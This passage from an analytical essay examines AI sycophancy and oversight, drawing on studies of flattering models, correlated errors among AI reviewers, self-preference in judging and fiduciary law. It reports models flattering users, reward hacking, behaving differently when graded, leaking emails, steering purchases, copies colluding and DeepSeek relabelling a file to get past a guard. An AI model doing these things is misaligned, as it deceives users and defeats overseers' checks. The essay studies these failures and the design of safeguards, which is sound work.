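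Unlike a person, a model can consult a copy of itself that never had the information. Christian and Mazor gave each model the verdict of a copy that had seen the same dispute with the parties labelled "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted its blind copy's verdict 79% of the time, and its sycophancy fell well below its level with the instructions alone. But it accepted verdicts that favoured the user more often (83%) than verdicts that went against the user (76%).

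Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy, because the model had been given an unbiased answer and overrode it. "Knowing" may be too strong, since a trained habit of siding with the user could outweigh the unbiased answer in its prompt without any decision to flatter. Sending the user the blind copy's answer directly would be safer than letting the informed model revise it.

### Opinions that leak through

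Hiding an opinion is difficult because ordinary language can reveal it. In the loan application test, the models could write their own censored prompts for a blind copy. GPT-4.1 never mentioned the person's race or gender outright, but it left "he" or "she" in up to a third of its prompts. Qwen did so in most of its prompts.

Rephrasing a claim as a question can also reveal the user's opinion. Bhalla and Gligorić tested leading questions, such as whether the writer was not "certainly" in the wrong. These generally swayed models less than statements did, but on debate questions Gemma 3 still gave the user's preferred answer about 1.7 times as often when a leading question expressed certainty. Even a plain question can hint at the answer the user hopes for. Asking whether it is safe to stop taking a drug probably reveals more than asking what happens when people stop.

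A chatbot may also have access to the user's opinion from outside the current conversation. Many chatbots store facts about their users, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user profile placed just before a message made models more agreeable. A fresh copy therefore starts without the user's opinion only if the developer switches off such memory. Rewriting the latest message would not remove an opinion stored from an earlier conversation.

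Sometimes an adviser needs to know the user's opinion to give good advice. If a user is convinced that she should stop taking her medication, her conviction is a warning sign, and a neutral question about the drug would hide it. Dubois and colleagues caution that automatic rephrasing could change what users mean, particularly on medical subjects. Similarly, if a ruler hides his aims, as Han Feizi advises, his ministers cannot help him achieve them.

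Reversal also misses some flattery, because it detects only answers that change with the user's opinion. A model that calls every poem wonderful would score zero on SWAY, although experts rate unwarranted praise as highly sycophantic. A tester could catch this by presenting the poem as a rival's work, much as Christian and Mazor swapped the two sides of a dispute. A model that imitates frankness, like the flatterer Plutarch describes, would be harder to catch. If it has learned that its grader rewards independence, it may give steady, independent answers on a pair of test prompts and go back to flattery where nothing suggests it is being graded.

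### Advisers who should change their minds

An adviser who never changes his answer would pass Plutarch's test, but he would be useless once the facts changed. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured whether training against sycophancy makes models more like this adviser. They asked four small open models questions. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, the researchers gave it a note with evidence for the correct answer.

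Before any special training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up about 70% of its right answers under pressure and corrected about 61% of its wrong ones when given evidence. The researchers then trained one version only to resist pressure and another to resist pressure and also accept evidence. The table shows the change in each rate, in percentage points.

| Type of question | Gives in to pressure (trained to resist) | Accepts evidence (trained to resist) | Gives in to pressure (trained on both) | Accepts evidence (trained on both) |
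|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematical problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training the model only to resist pressure worked, but it also made the model much worse at accepting evidence on two of the four types of question. The decline was greatest when the model had to check claims. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have counted the training as a success.

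Training on both skills removed most of the damage for this model, except that it gave in more often on mathematical problems. Results for the other models were mixed. Qwen3 8B rarely gave in before training, and training it to resist pressure made it give in more often on all four types of question.

Ma and colleagues also looked inside the models and found a likely reason for the trade-off. On the questions about misconceptions, they identified the 50 neurons (internal units) that contributed most to giving in and the 50 that contributed most to accepting evidence. The two groups shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model, so training that weakens one behaviour can easily weaken the other.

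Similarly, people in Tetlock's experiment who committed themselves early hardly shifted their views towards their listener's, but they also gave less thought to other points of view.

The trade-off may be avoidable. Bhalla and Gligorić removed Claude Sonnet's sycophancy by adding examples to its prompt, then checked whether it still responded to evidence for or against a claim, and it did. They ran this check on one model with debate questions, and they did not retrain the model. Tests of any remedy should sensibly report both how often the model gives in and how often it responds to evidence, since a low rate of giving in could mean either good judgement or stubbornness.

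### Professors and beginners

An honest adviser should give more weight to an expert's opinion than to a beginner's. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects and added a user's opinion that was always wrong. On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time. In other versions, the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate student or an expert such as a professor. These claims changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

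This makes it hard to excuse the agreement as respect for the user's knowledge. Wang and colleagues examined the internal activity of two of the models and found that it largely overlapped across users' different levels of expertise, so the models seem to have barely distinguished between them.

A courtier might also ignore a speaker's expertise, since he would agree with even an ignorant king. But he would pay close attention to who was speaking and what that person could do for him. He would probably also be more careful with a professor, who might later discover the mistake and resent the bad advice. The models did agree more often with "I believe" than with "They believe", as a flatterer would. However, Ma and colleagues found that evidence persuaded models less when it came as the user's own claim than when it came as a reference note, whereas a flatterer would be especially impressed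 by the king's evidence.

Some of this agreement may be closer to copying than to flattery. A few of the seven models, such as OPT and Pythia, were trained only to predict text, and a weak model that cannot answer the question may just repeat the letter in the prompt. Larger models with more training might well distinguish a professor from a beginner. Wang and colleagues also varied only what the user claimed to know. A test closer to life at court would vary the user's power, for example by telling the model that this user's rating will affect its future training. Højmark and colleagues' results for o3 suggest that some models would respond much more strongly to that than to a professorship.

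## Dissenters and independent reviewers

A ruler who hides or reverses his opinion can find out whether an adviser is following him, but not where he has gone wrong. For that he needs someone who disagrees with him or who checks the work separately. Courts gave a few people permission to criticise, and companies split jobs so that employees would check each other. Both safeguards rely on the second person thinking differently from the first, or at least wanting something different, which is harder to arrange when one language model checks another.

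### Permission to disagree

Niccolò Machiavelli thought a ruler could guard against flatterers only by letting people know that the truth would not offend him. But he also thought people would lose respect for a ruler if everyone could tell him the truth. In chapter 23 of *The Prince*, written around 1513, Machiavelli therefore advised a prince to choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only about what he asked. The prince should question them about everything, make it clear that he would favor the frankest, and then decide for himself.

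Machiavelli's example of a ruler who handled advice badly is the Emperor Maximilian, who kept his plans secret and consulted nobody. When he started to carry them out, his courtiers discovered and obstructed them, and he gave way. The example also counts against Han Feizi's advice that rulers hide their desires, because secrecy only postponed the disagreement to a worse moment.

Machiavelli's method gives an ambitious man a reason to sound frank, a skill Plutarch's cleverest flatterers already had. Machiavelli partly accepted this, writing that counsellors will think of their own interests and that a prince who is not wise himself will never get good advice.

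Under the Tang dynasty, imperial China had remonstrating officials, whose duty was to tell the emperor when he was wrong. The most famous, Wei Zheng, criticised Emperor Taizong for years, although he had earlier served a brother whom Taizong killed before taking the throne. His safety depended on Taizong's patience, and later critics were less lucky. In the 1560s, an official named Hai Rui sent the Jiajing Emperor a letter accusing him of neglecting the country. According to a well-known story, he bought his own coffin first. The emperor imprisoned Hai Rui, who got out only after the emperor died.

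Allowing people to disagree doesn't help if nobody does. From 1587, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the Catholic Church appointed a "devil's advocate" to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for instance by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to make the case against her. Hitchens believed what he said, and experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that a dissenter's sincerity matters.

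### Sincere and appointed dissent

In Nemeth's first experiment on the subject, people in groups of four discussed a personal injury case by computer, but the messages they received came from a script. Each person chose how much compensation the victim should get, and all favoured a low figure. In some groups, the script had one member argue for high compensation, and the others learned either that this was his real opinion or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases.

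Afterwards, everyone listed their thoughts about the case. People who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of what they already believed. The exercise seems to have made the second group more sure of their views.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tried to make devil's advocates more effective. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the experimenters' accomplice typed the same scripted objections in each group. In one version, the others did not know what the devil's advocate really thought. In another they knew that she disagreed with her script, and in a third they knew that she agreed with it. None of these versions made a significant difference to the number or quality of solutions proposed afterwards. Only a dissenter who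 had not been asked to play devil's advocate led people to propose more solutions, and more creative ones.

Nemeth's explanation is that people see little point in arguing seriously with someone who is playing a role, because they can't change that person's mind. She also told an interviewer, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a single real challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong.

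These experiments measured how listeners thought, not whether anyone found a mistake. Sincerity matters more when the dissent is an opinion than when it is a discovery other people can check. A devil's advocate who discovers that a miracle was faked has done something useful whatever he believes.

### Splitting a job

Companies usually rely on the separation of duties rather than on dissent. One employee authorises a payment, another makes it and a third records it. A manager who approves an invoice from a fake supplier can't send the money, and the clerk who sends it can't hide it in the accounts, so either of them would need an accomplice to steal.

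A thief who needs an accomplice risks being reported by the people he asks. Suppose one colleague in ten would help and the other nine would report him. If he needs one accomplice, he gets caught nine times out of ten before he has taken anything, and if he needs two, he succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Nick Leeson, a trader for the British bank Barings in Singapore, could hide his losses without an accomplice because he ran both the trading and the office that settled and recorded the trades. His losses came to more than £800 million, and the bank collapsed in 1995.

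A separate checker may still depend on the person he checks. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, although about 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

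The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants, assigned their auditors and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants responded by polluting less. The researchers also repeated some of the measurements and, in the second year, paid auditors for accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from plants no longer choosing and paying their own auditors.

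### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of the faults in a piece of work. If their misses are independent, the faults that both miss are 20% of 20%, or 4%. If the reviewers are identical, they miss the same 20%, and the second one was a waste of money. The general formula is:

share missed by both = p² + φ × p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of faults each reviewer misses, and φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. If φ is 0.39, the pair misses 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16, or about 10% of the faults. An independent second reviewer would catch 80% of what the first one missed, but this one catches only 49%.

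Adding reviewers does not help much when their opinions are correlated. Statisticians estimate that k correlated opinions are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones, where φ is the average correlation between pairs of opinions. With φ at 0.39, nine reviewers are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and a thousand to less than 2.6.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models voting together were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

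All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs. They were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent, so their agreement was much weaker evidence that they were right than it appeared.

Some overlap is natural, because hard questions are hard for everybody. To account for this, Kohli grouped the questions by how much people disagreed about them, but difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. People also share mistakes. Kohli roughly estimated that ten people's answers were worth four to six independent ones, about twice as many as the nine models' answers were worth.

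*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across many more models. On one leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more, but accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models sharing more of their mistakes. A developer who switches to a more accurate reviewer model may therefore get a less independent review.

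Models from different companies can also be very similar. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The overlap looks even larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas the usual range for people is 0.1 to 0.3. This comparison is fairly loose, because the human range comes from other research and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

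### Models that review themselves

A company may want a second model as a reviewer because it suspects a model will favour its own work. The evidence for this is mixed. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared AI judges with human ones and found that most of the AI judges over-rated answers from their own model family. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no clear bias either way.

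A model may choose its own answer because the answer is right, or by chance when it is unsure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) tested whether models favour AI writing and found no detectable extra preference for their own text. If models mostly favour AI writing in general, using a different model as the reviewer will not remove that preference.

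The evidence is clearer that models rate their own recent actions leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes and emails. The same action appeared either earlier in the conversation as the model's own or in a new conversation, where a user presented it. The models were generally more lenient when the action appeared as their own. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it saw the leak in a new conversation, but 0 when it had apparently just sent the document itself.

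Telling a model that it had written something made little difference by itself. The action's position in the conversation mattered, and the effect was strongest when the model really had produced the action. This resembles the way people defend decisions they have already made. It also means a fresh copy of the model is a better reviewer than the copy that did the work, and using one requires almost no extra resources.

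A fresh copy of a model still interprets a task the same way as the original. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten current models review each other's code and their own. Each model saw 1,090 wrong pieces of code and 1,090 correct ones, always in a new session and without information identifying the author. The table shows four of the reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
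|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

None of the ten reviewers was reliable. Each wrong piece of code had already got past the model that wrote it, so the obvious mistakes were gone. That made the test hard, but the remaining mistakes are the ones a second reviewer is meant to catch.

The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They were also much less likely to reject their own correct code. The effect was smaller for Claude Opus 5.5, which accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models', and four of the ten models showed no clear difference. This favoritism could happen without vanity, because a programmer's request often has more than one possible reading. A model that reads it oddly will write code to match, and a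 copy that reads it the same way will approve the code, whether or not it is what the programmer wanted.

### Criticism on request

A developer can also tell a model to argue against a plan, much as the Church appointed someone to argue against a candidate for sainthood. The model is then doing what it is asked, as a sycophantic model does. It may make no sense to ask whether the model means its objections. A more practical test is whether they depend on the facts, since a sincere critic objects when something is wrong and not otherwise.

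GPT-6 Astra did badly on this test in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. It rejected 58% of the correct code and only a slightly higher share of the wrong code, so its rejections gave the programmer almost no information. It was asked only to accept the code, reject it or abstain, not to be harsh. A reviewer like this looks independent, and a company that judged reviewers by how many problems they raised would probably choose it over Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same kind of fault when it contradicted users who sounded certain.

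A critic's sincerity doesn't matter if the critic can point to something others can check, such as an input that makes the program fail. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers were free to write and run tests. But even the best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote tests that the incorrect code failed and its correct counterpart passed in only 13% of cases.

When criticism is a matter of opinion, the person who asked for it may not take it seriously. Nemeth's participants dismissed the devil's advocate, and a user who tells a chatbot to attack her business plan may dismiss its criticism for the same reason: she knows it was assigned. She could instead ask several models, in separate conversations, what they think of the plan, without saying that it is hers or asking for criticism. If one model then disagrees with the rest, it does so without having been told to. Kohli's data suggest that such disagreement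 is a useful warning. The majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1% of the time when at least one did not.

This is close to Machiavelli's advice to consult a few counsellors, both separately and together. It works less well the more alike the counsellors are, because models that share a mistake will not contradict one another about it.

### Institutions made of copies

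Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that copying weakens human institutions more generally. People keep the same identity for life, so they can build a reputation, owe favours and be punished for breaking the rules. An operator can copy an AI agent, replace it or run it under a new name, which makes its reputation worth less and sanctions against it harder to enforce. Agents with different names may also share a model and its systematic errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right.

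A reputation gives a person a reason to behave well and helps others predict what he will do. Copying a model undermines the incentive but makes the information more useful, because a fault in one copy is probably present in all of them, whereas one accountant's dishonesty is little evidence about the next accountant.

Separation of duties has a more serious problem when the workers are copies of one model. It works on people because most colleagues would refuse to help a thief, and a thief cannot easily tell which ones would agree. If one copy of a model is willing to cheat, another copy given the same information probably is too, so asking it for help is much less risky. The agents that worked together to attack Hugging Face, for example, were nearly all copies of one model. Two copies may not need to communicate at all, because they can each come up with the same shortcut and the same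 excuse for it.

A copy of a model assigned to review work gets different instructions and sees the work from outside, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that this makes it stricter. Splitting a job between copies is probably better than giving it all to one, but the copies should not count as separate people.

Törnberg would hold the people or organisations that run AI agents responsible for them, and record which model did what. He would also choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and have them write down their assessments before they see each other's. He built some of these rules into MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers that he runs. He presents it as an illustration and says experiments still have to establish which human rules work on AI agents.

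### Reviewers from different families

Using a reviewer from a different family of models helps only partly, because the reviewers' errors still overlap. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the errors of 21 AI judges that checked product information for online shops. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If each judge missed 20% of the mistakes in the product information, two judges from the same family would both miss about 12.5% of them, compared with about 9.4% for two from different families and 4% for two whose errors were independent.

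Kohli found an even smaller benefit from using models from different families. The correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and talks in Korean, with 150 deliberate errors. Together, two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 64 of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. This is a large gain, although two independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found about 96.

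But GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Song also could not check the Claude reviews against the original output, and used a program to determine which errors each review had found. Using outside reviewers also had a drawback, since they sometimes flagged real features and tools as nonexistent.

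Another experiment suggests that a reviewer's ability matters at least as much as its model family. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A reviewer then checked each draft for bugs without running the program and submitted either the original or a corrected version. The table shows how many of the final programs worked.

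| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Using a different model as the reviewer does not guarantee better programs. GPT's review made Claude's programs worse overall, fixing three that had failed but breaking 13 that had worked. Claude's review greatly improved GPT's programs, but they were still slightly worse than the ones Claude wrote alone. GPT also gained a lot from reviewing its own drafts, so even a copy of the writer can be a useful reviewer when the first draft has many errors.

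Cuadron and Gupta also tried a check that did not rely on any model's opinion. They gave models projects of 20 requests, each building on the last, and ran hidden tests after every request. When a test failed, they told the model only that verification had failed and let it try one repair. This raised the share of projects the models completed from 51% to 59%, although the repairs sometimes broke other parts of the program. Models repaired more of their mistakes when they learned which test had failed. The tests came from the projects' human developers and contained information the model lacked about what the program should do. A second model that reads the same request and code also lacks this information, whichever company built it.

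## Rules against conflicts of interest

English judges decided long ago that reviewing a trustee's deals involving property in his care would often fail to uncover wrongdoing, so they took away his profit whether or not he had been dishonest. A rule that doesn't depend on motive looks promising for AI, because nobody has to work out why a model acted as it did. However, the same penalty can't be applied to a model that cheats on a test, because the model has no profit to hand over.

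### The market lease and the hotel

In the early eighteenth century a child inherited the lease of Romford Market, near London, and a Mr Sandford held it for him as trustee. When the lease was running out, Sandford asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused, apparently because he would have had to rely on the tenant's promise to pay, and a child's promise was not binding. Sandford then took the lease himself.

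The child, Keech, sued, and in 1726 the Lord Chancellor, Lord King, ordered Sandford to hand over the lease and the profit he had made from it. He did not accuse Sandford of fraud. In the decree, which Casemine's *Keech v. Sandford* reproduces, Lord King admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he thought that if trustees could keep leases that landlords refused to renew for children, landlords would rarely renew them for children. A trustee who wanted a lease would have little reason to press the landlord to renew it for the child, and nobody could tell afterwards how hard he had tried.

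Later judges explained why they did not examine a trustee's motives. In 1747 Lord Hardwicke refused to let a trustee keep trust land that another man had bought for him at a public sale, even though the bid was the highest. Hardwicke did not accept the defense that nobody could prove fraud, because the trustee had the power to conceal it. In 1803 Lord Eldon said that no court could find out the truth in most such cases.

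In *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928), the New York Court of Appeals applied a similar standard to business partners. Walter Salmon leased a hotel for 20 years from 1902. Morton Meinhard paid half the cost of turning it into shops and offices in return for a share of the profits, and Salmon managed the building. Less than four months before the lease ended, the owner offered Salmon a new one that also covered neighbouring land and could run for up to 80 years. Salmon took it through a company he controlled, and Meinhard heard about it only afterwards.

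The court thought Salmon had very likely acted in good faith, and accepted that Meinhard might look grasping because he had already done well out of the venture. It still awarded Meinhard half of the new lease, along with half of the obligations, but let Salmon keep one extra share so that he stayed in control. Salmon had kept the offer secret, so Meinhard never had the chance to compete for the lease, and the judges declined to guess whether he could have won it.

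### Taking back the profit

Lawyers call people like Sandford and Salmon fiduciaries, people the law requires to put someone else's interests before their own. Langbein (2005) explains in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* that if a trustee breaks this duty, a court can undo the deal, make him pay for any loss or make him surrender his gain.

Making a trustee surrender his profit matters mainly because it reduces the temptation to self-deal. Suppose a trustee can make $100,000 from a deal that costs the trust $20,000. If he had to repay only the loss, he would keep $80,000 even if the beneficiary found out. If he has to surrender the profit, he keeps nothing when he is caught. But he keeps the full $100,000 if nobody finds out, so with a 60% chance of discovery the deal still earns him $40,000 on average. Under this rule the beneficiary doesn't have to prove that the trustee lied,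 but someone still has to discover the deal.

The rule is still strict in England. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), three men had diverted a business opportunity from the companies they worked for. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) puts the profits they had to hand over at $134 million. The men argued that a fiduciary should be able to keep a profit he could have made without breaking his duty. The court refused to change the law, reasoning that the certainty of losing the profit discourages disloyalty. It noted that judges can soften the result by granting the fiduciary an allowance for his work and skill.

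A fiduciary can keep a profit if the principal agrees to it after learning all the relevant facts. Lord Hardwicke said he would have let the land sale stand if most of the people with a claim on the money had agreed. The exception makes sense because a principal who knows about the conflict can refuse, bargain or watch more closely.

Langbein thinks the rule against conflicts of interest is too strict for trustees. He points out that conflicts are everywhere and that many are harmless. A dentist who recommends a gold crown will profit from fitting it, but the patient may need the crown. Judges adopted the strict rule when courts were bad at establishing facts, but both the courts and trustees' records have since improved. Langbein would let a trustee defend a deal by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest.

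His argument has mixed implications for AI. A developer can record every command a model runs, which is a better record than most trustees keep. But a record of what a model did may not show why, and one of the original reasons for the strict rule was that motives are hard to prove.

### A delegate with nothing to lose

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the law of loyalty relies on people's self-interest to keep them loyal. A disloyal lawyer risks losing money, clients and possibly her liberty, but an AI has no income, reputation or freedom to protect. They also argue that duties of loyalty assume the delegate has judgement. A good delegate notices risks, knows the limits of his own knowledge and consults his principal when he is unsure. If an AI can't be relied on to do this, someone has to anticipate each problem and write the safeguard in advance.

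The point about self-interest is hard to answer. The UK Supreme Court said the profit rule is meant to deter people from giving in to human temptation, but a model has no money, so the threat of losing it cannot deter the model. The point about judgement applies less well to the profit rule. Lord King considered only who had ended up with the lease, not whether Sandford had judged the situation well.

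It is also unclear whom an AI should be loyal to. The company that trains a model, the company that builds a product on it and the user all influence what it does. Cheong and colleagues warn that complete loyalty to the user could be dangerous, since the model would ignore safety limits set by its developer. A model can also serve an outsider without being bribed, so an investigator looking for payments could miss it. Cheong and colleagues describe a case in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent.

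Developers could still copy part of the rule during training, when a model's score is something like a profit. They could give a score of zero to any attempt in which the model opened a file containing the answers, whether or not it used them. This would avoid arguments about what counts as cheating. Some honest passes would also score zero, much as Sandford lost a lease that the child could not have had anyway. But the penalty would catch only the kinds of access that developers thought to record, and it would not apply to a finished model, which no longer receives scores.

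### Who gains from a disloyal shopping agent

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example in which someone does make a profit. A user asks an AI shopping agent for an item that costs less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it from another seller for $450, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for and may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

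This is self-dealing in the strict sense, and the company benefits. Riedl and Desai compare it with a human buyer who has $10,000 to spend on 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000 and keeps the difference. The shopping agent keeps nothing for itself, and is more like a clerk who follows his employer's instructions without knowing the law.

Those instructions usually come in a system prompt, text that a company adds before the user's message and the user normally doesn't see. As of February 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked platform and developer instructions above the user's. Cheong and colleagues cite a study by Wu and others in which most of the 23 models tested recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

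Riedl and Desai also consider an agent that picks the more expensive seller because that seller opposes cruelty to animals, a cause the model's training taught it to favour. The user loses the same $25, but nobody has a profit to give up, so a court could only order someone to compensate her.

In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose placing the duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents. They agree with Cheong and colleagues that the software cannot bear the duty, since it is not a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment. A company is a legal person with assets, and it decides what the system prompt contains and whether to accept a commission, so the people who would be tempted by the profit also face the threat of losing it.

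Under the proposal, companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence an agent. They could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm those users. They would also need consent before using data from a task for another purpose, and before an agent took certain high-stakes actions. Disclosure alone would be weak protection, because users often cannot see the options an agent rejected.

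Existing law probably does not impose this duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that under American common law, a principal must directly control the person acting for her, and users do not control AI companies that way. Congress would therefore have to create the duty. They suggest starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance, and limiting the duty to tasks users delegate. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill that would forbid AI agents to benefit their providers at the user's expense, but in August it was still a discussion draft.

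The duty would also need an enforcer other than the user. Suppose a company earns a $15 commission on each of a million purchases like the one above. If one user in a thousand finds out and recovers the commission, the company gives up $15,000 and keeps almost $15 million. Few people would sue over $25. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough and also want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

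Flattery can create a similar conflict of interest, because users prefer flattering models and a company profits from keeping its users. A duty of loyalty might stop a company from training a chatbot to please users against their interests, though a court would find flattery harder to measure than a commission.

Most reward hacking is different. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023), an earlier proposal, distinguishes disloyal companies from AI systems that have learned the wrong goal. When o3 returned a stored answer instead of writing a fast program, OpenAI was not secretly earning a commission. A company may gain from an inflated test score, but it also loses when its own engineers rely on code that does not work. A duty of loyalty would give the company a reason to look for such faults and fix them, but not a method for doing so.

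### A rule in the prompt and a guard outside it

A company that wants a loyal model can tell it which actions are forbidden or make those actions impossible. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared these two approaches in 2,304 simulated tasks.

In each task, a model planned work for an organisation called Alpha and controlled a confidential file. It could pass the file to a specialist at Alpha or to one at another organisation, Beta. Using Beta's specialist was always worth 10 points. Using Alpha's was worth 10, 8, 5 or 2, and the pressure to use Beta's increased as this value fell. The file's original restriction barred sending it to Beta without approval or, in some tasks, without an authorised removal of sensitive material. A model that asked for approval could still earn 9 points.

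Four models faced each of 96 scenarios under six arrangements. In a quarter of the scenarios, the model could use an ordinary operation such as relabelling to make the file look free to leave, although the original restriction still applied. A program with fixed rules decided whether a violation had occurred. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points the violation rate rose with each of the three increases in pressure.

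| Arrangement | Violations in 384 tasks | Tasks completed within the rules | Rise per step of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 86.5% | 6.5 |
| Short rule in the prompt | 27 | 90.9% | 4.3 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 | 95.1% | 0 |
| Detailed rule and the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% | 0.9 |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 93.2% | 1.9 |
| Guard that checks the file's original restriction | 0 | 95.6% | 0 |

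The detailed rule and the guard that checked the original restriction each cancelled the effect of pressure completely. The short rule may not have weakened the effect at all, since the difference between 6.5 and 4.3 could be due to chance. Nobody had told the models with no rule about the restriction, so they were not disobeying it.

The detailed rule in the prompt and the guard were the two successful arrangements. With the rule, the models never tried to send the file to Beta improperly. With the guard, they tried in 51 of the 384 tasks, and the guard blocked every attempt. The models could then choose another action, and 44 of those 51 tasks still ended in a proper completion.

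The weaker guard failed only in the scenarios where relabelling was possible. In one, the model DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the guard would block the outside route, so it relabelled the file and then sent it. The trustee who bought land through another bidder used a similar tactic, which Lord Hardwicke defeated by considering who ended up with the land rather than who bid for it. The stronger guard likewise did not rely on the label. However, the models facing the weaker guard had an advantage because their instructions described what it checked.

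The detailed rule's success is less impressive than it first appears, because the rule named the workaround that the scenarios made available. It said that summarising, translating or relabelling a file did not remove the restriction. Rule-writers outside an experiment rarely know the workaround in advance. Riedl and Desai explain that the duty of loyalty exists partly because a principal cannot list everything a delegate must not do. Cheong and colleagues would point out that a model that needs such a list doesn't have loyalty in this sense.

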